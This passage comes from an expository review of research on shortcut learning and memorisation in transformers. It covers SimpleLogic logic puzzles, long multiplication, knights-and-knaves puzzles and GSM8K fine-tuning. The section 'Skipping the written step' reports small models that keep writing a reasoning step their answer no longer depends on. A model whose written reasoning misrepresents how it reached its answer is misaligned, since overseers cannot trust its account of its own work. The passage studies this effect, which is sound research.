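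The rise from 53.0% to 69.2% in the fourth row probably doesn't mean the model got better at deep puzzles. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024), with similar results, and noticed that the share of False answers grows with depth. In their rule-first test set, the answer is True for about 80% of the puzzles at depth 0 but only 24% at depth 6, so always answering False would score about 76% there.

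### Why more rules mean more True answers

If the facts stay the same, adding a rule can make more adjectives provable but never fewer, so the chance that a random query is provable can only rise with the number of rules. In the rule-first data, the answer is True for most puzzles with more than 40 rules and for 92.7% of those with exactly 80. This correlation follows from the logic itself, so writing the puzzles more carefully would not have avoided it.

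The same reasoning applies to other features. Extra facts also make a proof more likely, while rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues combine these in a "branching factor",

b = (number of facts + total number of adjectives in the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules),

and find that puzzles with a larger b are less often True. A model can also combine several features, and nobody can list all the combinations.

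These regularities differ between generators, which explains why a model that relies on them fails when the generator changes. Vompa and Tammet measured them in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), using their own versions of the two datasets. The number of times the query appears in a puzzle correlates with a True answer at 0.431 in the rule-first data and −0.068 in the label-first data. For the number of facts, the correlations are 0.123 and −0.171. That reversal also shows a limit of the argument from logic, which holds when everything else about the puzzle stays fixed, because a generator may vary several things at once.

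The number of rules is correlated with the label True in both datasets, though not to the same degree. A model that relies on this correlation will still make errors on label-first puzzles, but features whose correlation with the label disappears or reverses could cause more errors.

### The price of balancing

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues balanced the rule-first data so that this number no longer predicted the answer. Of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, 92.7% were True and only about 170 were False. Keeping the False puzzles and an equal number of True ones left 339. The puzzles with 38 rules were already split almost evenly between True and False, so 6,822 of 6,860 remained.

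Deleting puzzles in this way removes the leak but leaves few large puzzles, so the model would get little practice on them. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep both the original spread of sizes and the original number of examples, which meant generating many more puzzles and discarding most of them. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature are True, and p is above one half, balancing keeps a fraction 2(1 − p) of them. The generator must then produce

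k = 1 / [2(1 − p)]

times as many to make up the loss. For p = 0.927, k is about 6.8.

The puzzle size with the most uneven split of answers determines the total computation needed. Balancing puzzles with up to 80 rules required generating 5.6 million candidates, ten times the size of the dataset, which took 20 hours on a 40-core machine. Going up to 110 rules would have required over 100 times the size of the dataset and about 200 hours. The largest puzzles, about 10% of the data, were left unbalanced.

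BERT's accuracy on label-first puzzles of depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1% after training on the balanced data. Enström and colleagues found a similar gain in their replication, from 50.0% to 57.2%. The number of rules therefore accounted for part of the gap, but most of it remained.

The model trained on unbalanced data scored 95.5% on ordinary rule-first puzzles of depth 6 and 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the model's use of the rule count. But the balanced puzzles may also be somewhat harder, since the model trained on balanced data scored 94.4% on them and 97.0% on the ordinary ones. The 4.6-point difference between the two drops (7.2 and 2.6 points) is therefore a safer measure of the shortcut's effect.

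Balancing several features together costs more because combinations predict the answer better than single features do.

| Puzzles with | Share True | Data needed, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| and a branching factor of 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These multiples are minimums, because each is calculated for only one combination of values and others may be more lopsided. The figures in the table don't quite support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that removing many features jointly is computationally infeasible. Their generator would need roughly 110 hours to produce 55.6 times the data, which is slow but possible. A stronger objection is that the multiple grows quickly with every added feature, and that a model may rely on features nobody has thought to balance.

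Another option, which wastes fewer puzzles, is to generate them only at sizes where both answers are common. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) recommends this for a related task, deciding whether a set of sentences can all be true together. More sentences make True less likely, because each one adds a constraint. The chance of True is close to one half only within a narrow range of sizes, and the study draws its puzzles from that range. However, training then leaves out the easier sizes, and other features may still predict the answer within the range.

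### Do written proofs help?

A proof shows a model the procedure that it would otherwise have to learn from True or False labels alone. Enström and colleagues tested whether training on such worked solutions makes balancing unnecessary. They added proofs to the puzzles and trained BART, a text-generating model similar in size to BERT, to write a whole proof before giving the answer.

After training on rule-first data, this model answered 75.2% of label-first puzzles correctly across all depths. BERT, trained on answers alone in the same study, scored 84.7%. Balancing the number of rules raised this model's score to 83.2%, so it had probably been using that number even while writing proofs. Another copy, trained on label-first data, answered False too often on deep puzzles. On rule-first puzzles of depth 6, it scored 76.5% overall but answered only 3% of the True ones correctly.

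BART did much better when it wrote one step at a time. A conventional program applied the rule BART selected, updated the facts and returned the revised puzzle for the next step. Accuracy exceeded 99.8% for every combination of training and test data. Most of the few errors in the proofs came from rules that BART had copied wrongly, for example by writing "courageous" for "fearless".

Choosing one applicable rule is simpler than judging the whole puzzle, and the total number of rules helps little with it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of working in steps, because splitting up the proofs also produced nearly four million training examples, and the program did bookkeeping that the whole-proof model had to do itself.

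### Editing a puzzle until its answer flips

Vompa and Tammet edit puzzles instead of discarding them, which avoids the waste of balancing. Their method, r2, turns each puzzle into a nearly identical one with the opposite answer. The edited puzzles resemble the hand-edited sentence pairs and film reviews described earlier, but a program makes the edits, so they take little work.

To make a False puzzle True, the program adds a rule that completes a proof of the query and removes another rule with the same conclusion. In the small puzzle above, it could add "If frail and helpless and impatient, then disgusted" and remove "If frail and long and fancy, then disgusted". Forward chaining now proves the query on the third pass. The puzzle still has one fact and five rules, and only one rule has the conclusion "disgusted".

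Making a True puzzle False is harder, because a rule-first puzzle often contains several proofs of the same query. The program removes rules or facts one at a time until no proof remains, choosing removals that preserve the puzzle's depth. After most removals, it adds a replacement. A replacement rule has the same conclusion as the removed rule, but its conditions don't restore the proof.

Vompa and Tammet give a mathematical reason for keeping the two puzzles so similar. Suppose that a classifier multiplies a list of surface features φ by weights w and adds up the results. If Δφ is the difference between the features of the two puzzles, then separating their scores by a margin ε requires

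‖w‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖,

where the double bars denote the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Halving the difference between the puzzles doubles the minimum size of the weights. Standard training penalises large weights, so relying on surface features becomes costly.

The next table gives correlations with a True answer in the rule-first data.

| Feature | Original puzzles | Edited puzzles | Combined |
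|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Times the query appears | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

The combined correlations are small largely because the edited puzzles leak the answer in the opposite direction. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that a model might learn to recognise edited puzzles and apply the reverse rule to them.

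In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Chen and Chen tested language models on such pairs of nearly identical logical formulas, only one of which had a solution, and required both answers to be right. Many models that scored high on conventional measures tended to call every formula solvable, which gets every pair wrong.

### Balancing by search depth

Zhang and colleagues measured the depth of False puzzles by searching backward from the query for rules that could prove it. Vompa and Tammet found that most False puzzles balanced in this way are shallow when searched forward from the facts, because long chains are exponentially rarer than short ones in random sets of rules. Even with the pairs, a model could therefore learn that the answer is probably False if forward chaining stops early.

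They instead define the depth of a False puzzle as the number of forward passes before nothing new appears. The small puzzle above has a depth of 3 by this measure. Their training set contains 50,000 True and 50,000 False puzzles at every depth from 0 to 6, so depth alone no longer predicts the answer.

The spread of depths also matters because models need enough deep problems to learn from. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes models trained to search for paths in networks of linked points. Ordinary random networks contained too few long searches, but training data spread evenly over search lengths gave nearly perfect results. A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps also handled searches of 13 and 14 steps, but nothing longer.

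### When the pairs helped and when they did not

Vompa and Tammet trained small models from scratch. Their standard model has eight layers and about 2.2 million parameters. Its input is symbols instead of English, and each symbol has a tag marking it as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

They trained a model for each of the 16 combinations of four components:

- the answer-flipping pairs;
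- joint training on immediate answers and written proofs, which they call the corrective objective;
- two-way reading, which allows the model to use later parts of the puzzle when it processes earlier ones;
- an additional processing block in every layer.

All the models were trained on rule-first puzzles. Vompa and Tammet measured a component's contribution by comparing average accuracy with and without it on label-first puzzles of the same size and depth.

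For immediate answers, joint training raised accuracy by 18.9 points and two-way reading raised it by 8.4. The additional block made no reliable difference. The pairs added 7.1 points in models that also had joint training. Without it, they lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on average, though the effect varied widely between combinations.

The following accuracies, in percent, come from individual eight-layer models.

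| Type of answer and training | Rule-first test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no added components | 87.9 | 56.8 |
| Immediate, pairs only | 55.7 | 58.2 |
| Immediate, joint training and two-way reading | 98.4 | 81.0 |
| Immediate, joint training, two-way reading and pairs | 98.4 | 85.7 |
| After a written proof, no added components | 95.4 | 81.1 |
| After a written proof, pairs only | 99.1 | 94.5 |

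In the second row, where the surface regularities were weakened, the model did little better than chance even on puzzles from its own generator. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the model needed those regularities to make any progress in training and had no usable signal without them. Balanced data can thus stop a model from learning a shortcut without enabling it to learn the procedure. Balancing by depth was not enough on its own, since the model in the first row was trained with it and still scored only 56.8% on label-first puzzles. The experiment did not include models without depth balancing, so the separate effect of depth balancing is unknown.

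Ye, Fu and colleagues describe a related effect in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025). The task is to decide whether a chain of links connects two points in a network. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for distances up to 3^L, but not beyond. Training examples within that limit push the model towards the correct procedure, while those beyond it push it towards the shortcut of answering yes when both points have many links. Removing the examples that were too hard led ordinary transformers to learn the correct procedure too.

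This is almost the reverse of AFLite, which removes the easiest examples. A lack of layers can't fully explain the results on SimpleLogic, because BERT has enough layers for every puzzle in the dataset and still learned shortcuts. Training can fail to find a solution that the network is able to represent, and the joint training on proofs seems to have helped with this problem.

Because the pairs double the data, Vompa and Tammet also compared training sets with equal numbers of examples. Over three runs, accuracy on label-first puzzles averaged 76.9% without pairs and 85.1% with them. Both conditions used joint training and two-way reading. The individual gains varied considerably (a standard deviation of 6.4 points), so the 8.2-point average is only a rough estimate. The full doubled dataset gave almost the same accuracy, 85.2%, so the extra data doesn't account for the improvement in immediate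 answers.

### How far the reply reaches

Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT "always fails to generalize" to other distributions. Vompa and Tammet have a counterexample for networks of the same general kind, which shows that learning logic from examples does not inevitably lead to reliance on a shortcut. With joint training, two-way reading and pairs, a 128-layer model trained only on rule-first puzzles correctly answered 100.0% of label-first puzzles within the sizes and depths of its training data, without writing out a proof. It did equally well on their version of the third variant.

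The reply also weakens the argument that balancing takes too many resources. Balancing by deletion relies on rare puzzles turning up by chance, while editing creates them directly. One edited copy per original was enough to reduce the correlation of every feature Vompa and Tammet measured to 0.131 or less. But the claim that nobody can identify and remove all such features still stands. Vompa and Tammet say that their method does not fully remove the more complex ones and is difficult to implement.

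Other evidence suggests that their models did not learn plain forward chaining, which needs about one layer per step, so eight layers should be ample for a depth of 6. On label-first puzzles, models that answered immediately needed 48 layers to stay within one percentage point, at every depth, of the accuracy reached with written proofs. On puzzles of depth 7 to 12, deeper than any in training, even the 128-layer model scored 93.2% with immediate answers and 98.3% with written proofs. On puzzles that were also up to twice as large, it scored 78.0% and 83.0%, respectively.

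Adding layers did not help without joint training. A 32-layer model with pairs and two-way reading but no joint training scored 61.6% on label-first puzzles, slightly less than the eight-layer version. RL after the supervised training also did not meaningfully improve performance on the other generators, whether the reward depended on the final answer alone or also on the individual steps.

Written steps matter for larger models as well. Vompa and Tammet gave SimpleLogic puzzles to several open models with about 30 billion parameters, without training them on the task. When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy on label-first puzzles was near chance from depth 2 onward. When Qwen 3 could write out its reasoning, it scored above 90% on both kinds of puzzle. Its failures when answering immediately are therefore weak evidence about whether it can carry out the procedure.

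Success on SimpleLogic may also not carry over to other logic problems. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) found that a model fine-tuned on SimpleLogic did no better on other logic datasets. That model was trained without answer-flipping pairs, and Vompa and Tammet tested theirs only on puzzles from the three SimpleLogic generators, so it is still unknown whether their remedies would improve performance on a different kind of logic problem.

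## Multiplication, truth-teller puzzles and school mathematics: measuring how much is recalled

The models trained on SimpleLogic made errors because they relied on features such as the number of rules. A fine-tuned model can also score well by recalling all or part of a solution from its training data. Researchers have measured this recall in long multiplication, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and school mathematics. They disagree about whether a large amount of recall means that a model has failed to learn the procedure.

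### Matching the parts of a multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, argued that language models solve multi-step problems largely by matching parts of them to parts of the training examples. In one of their tests, long multiplication, GPT-4 without extra training got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right.

They describe a calculation as a computation graph, in which arrows lead from each value to the values that depend on it. The graph for 7 × 49 looks like this:

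```
7, 9 --> 63 --> digit 3 -----------------------------+
            \-> carry 6 --+                          +--> 343
7, 4 --> 28 --------------+--> 34 --> digits 3, 4 ---+
```

The upper row multiplies 7 by 9 and splits 63 into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. The lower row multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the carry, which gives 34. Joining 34 and 3 gives 343. The longest path has five arrows, so the graph has a depth of 5.

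A worked solution writes out such a graph in sentences. For 35 × 90, the steps are to multiply the digits of 35 by 0 and then by 9, which gives 0 and 315, shift the 315 one place to the left, and add. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems of up to four digits by two, with answers only, and another on worked solutions to problems of up to three digits by two.

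Both copies were nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes they had trained on. On larger problems, the accuracy of the answers-only copy dropped sharply, and the copy trained on worked solutions failed entirely. Training for much longer, which cost $50,000 for the answers-only copy, did not improve accuracy on larger problems. Training on every problem up to five digits by five digits would have been unaffordable, at about $12 million with answers alone and $700 million with written steps.

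To test the matching hypothesis, they took each value in the steps that the model wrote, together with all the values used to compute it, and counted how often exactly that piece of graph occurred in the training data. In 7 × 49, the piece ending in 34 consists of 7, 9, 4, 63, 28, the carry 6 and 34 itself. The solution of 7 × 249 contains the same piece, so it would count as a match. It does not contain the piece ending in 343, because there the calculation continues into another column.

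Such pieces occurred significantly more often in training for the test problems that the model got right than for those it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign of pattern matching, though they acknowledged that it is only a correlation. Part of the difference is built into the comparison, because wrong answers usually come from solutions with mistakes, and a piece with a mistake can never match the training solutions, which contain none. A model that followed the procedure but made occasional mistakes would show the same difference.

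Their count of errors is stronger evidence. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the worked solutions in training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the written steps. The model can't have got those answers by following its own steps faithfully. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had seen many products, without the steps, in its original training data.

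They also gave a theoretical reason to expect failure on long problems. If each of n steps goes wrong independently with probability ε, and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance of getting them all right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 steps, that is 37% with an error rate of 1% but 99% with an error rate of 0.01%. The limit on what a model can do therefore depends on its error rate, and the argument does not show how low training can push that rate.

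### Why the middle digits are hard

Some digits of a product are easy to get without doing the whole multiplication. Dziri and colleagues measured how much a set of input digits X reveals about an output digit Y by

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if X reveals nothing about Y and 1 if it determines Y. When both numbers have four digits, their last digits determine the last digit of the product, and their first digits come close to determining its first (0.79). For the four digits in the middle, no single input digit or pair of digits gives a value above 0.01.

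A model trained only on answers therefore finds easy correlations at both ends of the product and almost none in the middle. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, where they trained a small two-layer model from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It learned the first digit and the last two quickly, learned the third from the end later, and never learned the other four. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. A twelve-layer model did no better, although Bai and colleagues cite a much larger fine-tuned model, with two billion parameters, that levelled off at 95%. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that when models learn addition, the order in which they learn the digits also follows the correlations in the data.

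The middle digits are hard because they depend on so much else. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call those of the two factors aᵢ and bⱼ. Column k of the multiplication then has the running sum

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁,

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to its right. The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34, column 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the answer gets a 0 and the carry is 1. Column 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the product is 408. With four-digit factors, a middle column adds up as many as four products plus a carry that depends on every column before it.

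Bai and colleagues taught the same two-layer network to multiply in two ways. In the first, they began with written steps and deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps after each pass through the data. By the end, the model wrote no steps and got 100% of test problems right. In the second, they kept the answers-only data and added a penalty to the training objective whenever the running sums ĉₖ could not be read off the network's internal values. This raised accuracy to 99%. The network had already been large enough to multiply but had lacked a training signal about the intermediate results. The SimpleLogic models also gave more accurate immediate answers when they were trained on written proofs at the same time.

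Putting a space between digits is an even simpler change that also works well. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer model on a million products of four-digit numbers, with answers only. Without spaces, the model got 1% of answers right. With spaces, it got between 78% and 89% right across three runs. They tried the version without spaces only once, but the difference is far too large to be an accident of one run. Spaces plausibly help because each one gives the model a position where it can work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one.

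This model does seem to compute carries. Satariyan and colleagues paired problems that had the same sum of products in one column but different carries into it. They copied the model's internal values at the space before that column's digit from one problem to the other. In one middle column, this changed the digit to the one the new carry required in as many as 84% of cases. Nearly all of the model's remaining mistakes were off by one, which is what a slightly wrong carry would produce. They had also balanced the training data by number of carries, because problems with many carries are rare among random numbers. They did not try unbalanced data, so nobody knows how much the balancing contributed.

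The model reached 100% when it was allowed to write steps, but the steps have to be small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small model that scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication despite training on worked solutions. Asked for 983 × 43, it calculated all six partial products correctly but added them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269. Its training solutions added up to nine numbers in a single step. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves, for an idealised kind of transformer, that the written steps for a multiplication must grow at least in proportion to the length of the numbers.

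Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication is hard to learn only because the numbers are written in a row. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, it made no errors on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. This is a much stronger result on larger problems than anything in *Faith and Fate*, but the grid already contained the partial products, and the training data gave the correct next state for every intermediate state. A transformer trained on the same grids learned the individual updates perfectly but failed when it had to apply them repeatedly.

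Transformers can now handle numbers longer than those they were trained on, but their accuracy still drops sharply beyond some length. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reviews work in which special data formats let them handle numbers two to three times longer than in training, with high but imperfect accuracy. The failures of 2023 are therefore better evidence of what GPT-3 learned from one data format than of what transformers can learn.

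### Skipping the written step

The correct answers that GPT-3 gave after faulty steps raise the question of when a model stops using the steps it writes. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this in small transformers trained from scratch on two million short calculations. A typical one is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts, and −1 becomes 96. The test of whether a model used the middle step was to replace the first number in that step with a random one. The final answer should change if the model works from the written step, but stay the same if it ignores the step and works from the original problem.

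Models trained on error-free calculations used the written step. Wang and colleagues then put a random number into 1% of the problems and 10% of the middle steps, and left the final answers unchanged. Early in training, the model worked from its written step and predicted about 90% of the final answers correctly. It then seemed to compare the written step with the problem, and its predictions became very uncertain when the two didn't match. Later it switched to working directly from the problem, and its accuracy rose to about 99%. It still wrote the step, but the step no longer affected the answer.

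When the written steps contained few enough errors, models never began to skip the step, even when skipping it would have predicted the answers slightly better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since finishing from the written step takes one operation and starting from the problem takes two. When they made the first step more complicated, models tolerated more errors before they began to skip. Errors in worked solutions can teach a model to disregard its own reasoning, and longer training can make this worse. The model that ignored its step was still calculating the answer rather than recalling it, as was the multiplication model whose written steps Bai and colleagues had gradually removed.

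In another experiment, certain numbers in the problem provided a shortcut. The calculations had the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, modulo 38. If c is 0, the answer is always 0. If c is 19, it is 0 when a − b is even and 19 when a − b is odd. Wang and colleagues also counted c = 2 as a shortcut, although it only halves the number of possible answers. For these three values of c, changing the written step affected the model's answer less, and the model more often reached the right answer after a wrong step. They concluded that shortcuts make written reasoning less faithful.

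That conclusion may be right, but their measurements would differ in the same direction even for a model that always used its written step. No replacement for d can change the answer when c is 0, and a random replacement leaves it unchanged half the time when c is 19. Such a model would therefore keep its answer in about 52% of cases on the three shortcut values, compared with about 8% over all values of c. The experiment with faulty steps doesn't have this problem, because modulo 97 a different number in the step always requires a different answer.

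### A memorisation score for truth-teller puzzles

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Ann and I are of the same kind". If Ben is a knight, his statement is true, so Ann is also a knight. If Ben is a knave, his statement is false, so Ann is of the other kind, again a knight. Her statement about Ben is therefore true, and he is a knave. If Ann instead says "Ben is a knight", the same reasoning shows that both are knights.

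Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used small changes like this one to measure recall. A program generated the puzzles, with two to eight people, and replaced one statement or part of a statement in such a way that the answer changed. It also made changes of wording only, such as new names or a different order of statements. A model that has learned the procedure should solve both versions, while one that recalls the training puzzle should solve only the original. The score is

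memorisation = accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 80 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 30 of those 80 in their changed form, its accuracy is 0.8, its consistency is 0.375 and its memorisation score is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. In other words, it solved 50 of the 100 puzzles only in the version it had trained on. A score near zero can mean either that the model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so the score is informative only alongside the accuracy.

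Inconsistency can also come from unreliable reasoning. A model that recalls nothing and solves any puzzle, original or changed, with probability p would score p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Scores well above 0.25 are hard to explain without recall, provided the changed puzzles are about as difficult as the originals, which Xie and colleagues designed them to be.

They fine-tuned two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, separately for each number of people, in most cases on 1,000 puzzles. One version of the training data had only the answers and another had worked solutions. Both models solved nearly all the easier training puzzles. On training puzzles with eight people, memorisation scores reached about 50%, twice what unreliability alone could produce. Scores were higher on harder puzzles, and higher for changes to the logic than for most changes of wording. They were generally lower for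 GPT-4o-mini, the more capable model. When a puzzle reversed the roles, so that knights lied, accuracy was close to zero, an early example of a model failing to follow changed instructions.

### Recall and learning at the same time

The same fine-tuning made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally raised accuracy on puzzles of all other sizes, even when the training data contained no reasoning steps. After GPT-4o-mini was trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only their answers, its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from near zero to 52%. Guessing would get all eight people right once in 256 attempts. Since there are about 10²⁴ different puzzles of this size, the model can't have recalled the test puzzles either.

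Xie and colleagues conclude that models learn to reason as they memorise. The two can rise together partly because of how the memorisation score is calculated. It multiplies the share of training puzzles the model solves by the share of those it fails after the puzzle is changed. During training, the second share fell while the score rose. Suppose that a model at first solves 30% of the training puzzles and fails the changed version of 80% of those. Its score is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it later solves 90% and fails the changed version of half of them, its score is 0.45. It now recalls more puzzles, but it also solves 45% of them in both versions, up from 6%. A rising score is therefore compatible with better reasoning and is not by itself a sign of harm.

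One of their other arguments is weaker. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong, so it was not recalling correct answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the people whose roles were still right in those answers. But they had reversed the roles of between one and all of the people in each puzzle, chosen at random. If every number was equally likely, an average of three out of five roles were wrong in a five-person puzzle, so most of the individual labels were wrong too. The model may have become familiar with the form of the task instead. GPT-4o-mini did not improve on five-person puzzles when all the training answers were wrong, though it did when no more than half were.

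Faulty worked solutions did less damage than wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini still improved when one step in every solution came from another puzzle, or when all the steps were shuffled, as long as the final answers were right. It learned more slowly and less well than from correct solutions, especially when the steps were shuffled. These models may have learned mainly from the answers, much as the arithmetic models of Wang and colleagues came to ignore unreliable steps.

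Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-3 learned to solve problems of the sizes it was trained on, but no larger ones. These results may differ from theirs because the tasks and tests differ. A model can answer a five-person or an eight-person puzzle with a short list of roles, whereas a longer multiplication requires more digits and longer chains of carries. Gains were also smaller on the largest puzzles than on those with up to six people.

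Following a procedure can itself require recall. Anyone who multiplies 7 by 49 on paper recalls that 7 × 9 is 63 and combines such facts in the right order. A model that has seen the parts before may therefore still be able to combine them. Failure on new combinations would be evidence against this, and GPT-3 did fail on them when the numbers were longer. But the puzzle experiments show that heavy recall of training examples does not imply this kind of failure, so it is wrong to claim as a general rule that a model which memorises has not learned.

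These results do not show that the models learned the correct procedure. All the puzzles came from the same generator, and a model can score well on new puzzles of the same kind while using a shortcut. BERT, for example, scored above 95% on new SimpleLogic puzzles while relying partly on the number of rules. Xie and colleagues found that surface features can help predict which training puzzles a model had only recalled. They used a simple classifier to separate three-person puzzles that GPT-4o-mini solved consistently from those it did not, based on the words and length of the puzzle, its worked solution and the model's response. The classifier's AUC was 0.79 when GPT-4o-mini had been fine-tuned on worked solutions and 0.63 when it had been fine-tuned on answers. Finding out whether the consistent solutions also depend on surface features would require a test with puzzles generated in a different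 way.

The absolute scores in this study are now out of date. Without fine-tuning, the best ordinary models of 2024 solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles and 67% of puzzles with 18 people.

### Accuracy before memorisation

A model may reproduce every training solution word for word by the end of fine-tuning, and we then can't tell from its training accuracy what it has learned. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) studied what happens before that point in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* They fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on worked solutions from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of harder competition problems.

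In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. The training solution begins "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May". A partly trained model might write "In May, Natalia sold half as many clips as in April" and reach the correct total of 72. Or it might double 48 and get 144. Later in training, it may copy the training solution exactly. The copy is correct whether or not the model could solve the problem before, so Kang and colleagues count only the accuracy it reached before copying.

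To decide when a model has memorised a solution, they use perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) log P),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole training solution and n is the number of tokens in it. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it is certain of every token, the perplexity is 1. A solution counts as memorised once its perplexity falls to a threshold p or below. The accuracy before memorisation is the best accuracy that the model reached on the problem while the perplexity was still above p. If its current accuracy is lower than that, the current figure counts instead.

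Here is an invented example with a threshold of 1.2. Accuracy is the share of correct answers when the model attempts the problem several times.

| | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 | Accuracy before memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A: accuracy | 40% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Problem A: perplexity | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.05 | |
| Problem B: accuracy | 0% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Problem B: perplexity | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.04 | |

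After the third pass, the model has memorised both solutions and answers both problems perfectly. Before it memorised them, it could usually solve problem A in its own words but hardly ever problem B.

The average of this number over all the training problems closely matched test accuracy. Kang and colleagues varied the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters), the amount of training data and the number of passes through it. Differences in average accuracy before memorisation accounted for most of the resulting differences in test accuracy, with R² values of 0.94 on GSM8K and 0.95 on MATH for Llama, and 0.97 and 0.88 for Gemma, where 1 would mean a perfect prediction. The measure could be used to distinguish even models that had nearly identical, almost perfect training accuracy but very different test scores.

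They chose the threshold p to make the prediction as good as possible, which makes these figures look better than they should. In a check on Llama and GSM8K, however, a threshold chosen using one to three training runs also worked well for the other runs, and a threshold chosen using half of the test problems worked for the other half. Anyone using the method still needs some test results to set the threshold.

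The measure also applies to individual problems. Kang and colleagues gave fine-tuned models their own training problems and made them start the solution with "First" or "We know that", which prevented them from simply copying the training solution. Accuracy, which had been almost perfect, fell considerably. It fell much further on problems where accuracy before memorisation had been low, apparently because the model had learned little about them except the text of the solution.

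In these results, all the better-trained models memorised their training data, so memorisation alone did not distinguish the good models from the bad. The important difference was whether a model had learned to solve a problem before it memorised the solution, and this varied from problem to problem within a single model.

### Collecting more of the problems a model only recalls

If a model can only recite the solution to a problem, it probably needs more practice on problems like it. Kang and colleagues turned this into a procedure for collecting data:

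1. Fine-tune a model on the current data and compute its accuracy before memorisation on every original training problem.
2. Select the problems where this is below 75%.
3. Have a GPT model write new versions of them, and add these to the data.
4. Repeat, five times in all, training a new model each time.

On GSM8K, this reached a given test accuracy with half as many examples as adding new versions of randomly chosen problems. On the easier levels of MATH, using DeepSeekMath 7B, it was 1.5 times as efficient. It also did better than two other ways of picking difficult problems. One was based on how much the question helped a model predict the solution. The other used the number of lines in the solution for GSM8K and the official difficulty level for MATH.

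Like AFLite, this method shifts the training data towards problems that are hard for a model, but it keeps the easy ones. It judges difficulty by whether the model being trained can solve a problem without copying, whereas AFLite uses the predictions of simple classifiers.

However, accuracy before memorisation does not distinguish a procedure from a shortcut. A model that applied the "altogether" rule to the invented word problems would score equally well in training and on a test from the same source, without memorising anything. The measure would predict its test score perfectly without revealing the shortcut. Kang and colleagues tested their models only on problems from the same source as the training data.

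The collection procedure might still help in such a case. The problems that the keyword rule gets wrong would fall below the 75% threshold, so new versions of them would weaken the leak. This would work only if the rewriting kept the feature that misleads the model, and if the model did not learn to recognise the rewritten problems by their style. Nobody has yet tested the method on data with a known shortcut.

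## Sokoban and the 24 card game: instructions that never change

The models that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on knights-and-knaves puzzles scored close to zero when a puzzle reversed the roles, so that knights lied. A model can fail such a test because it never learned to solve the puzzles, or because it still applies the old rules and ignores the new ones. An ordinary test score does not distinguish between these causes. The distinction matters in the dispute over whether SFT memorises while RL generalises.

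### New rules for cards and street directions

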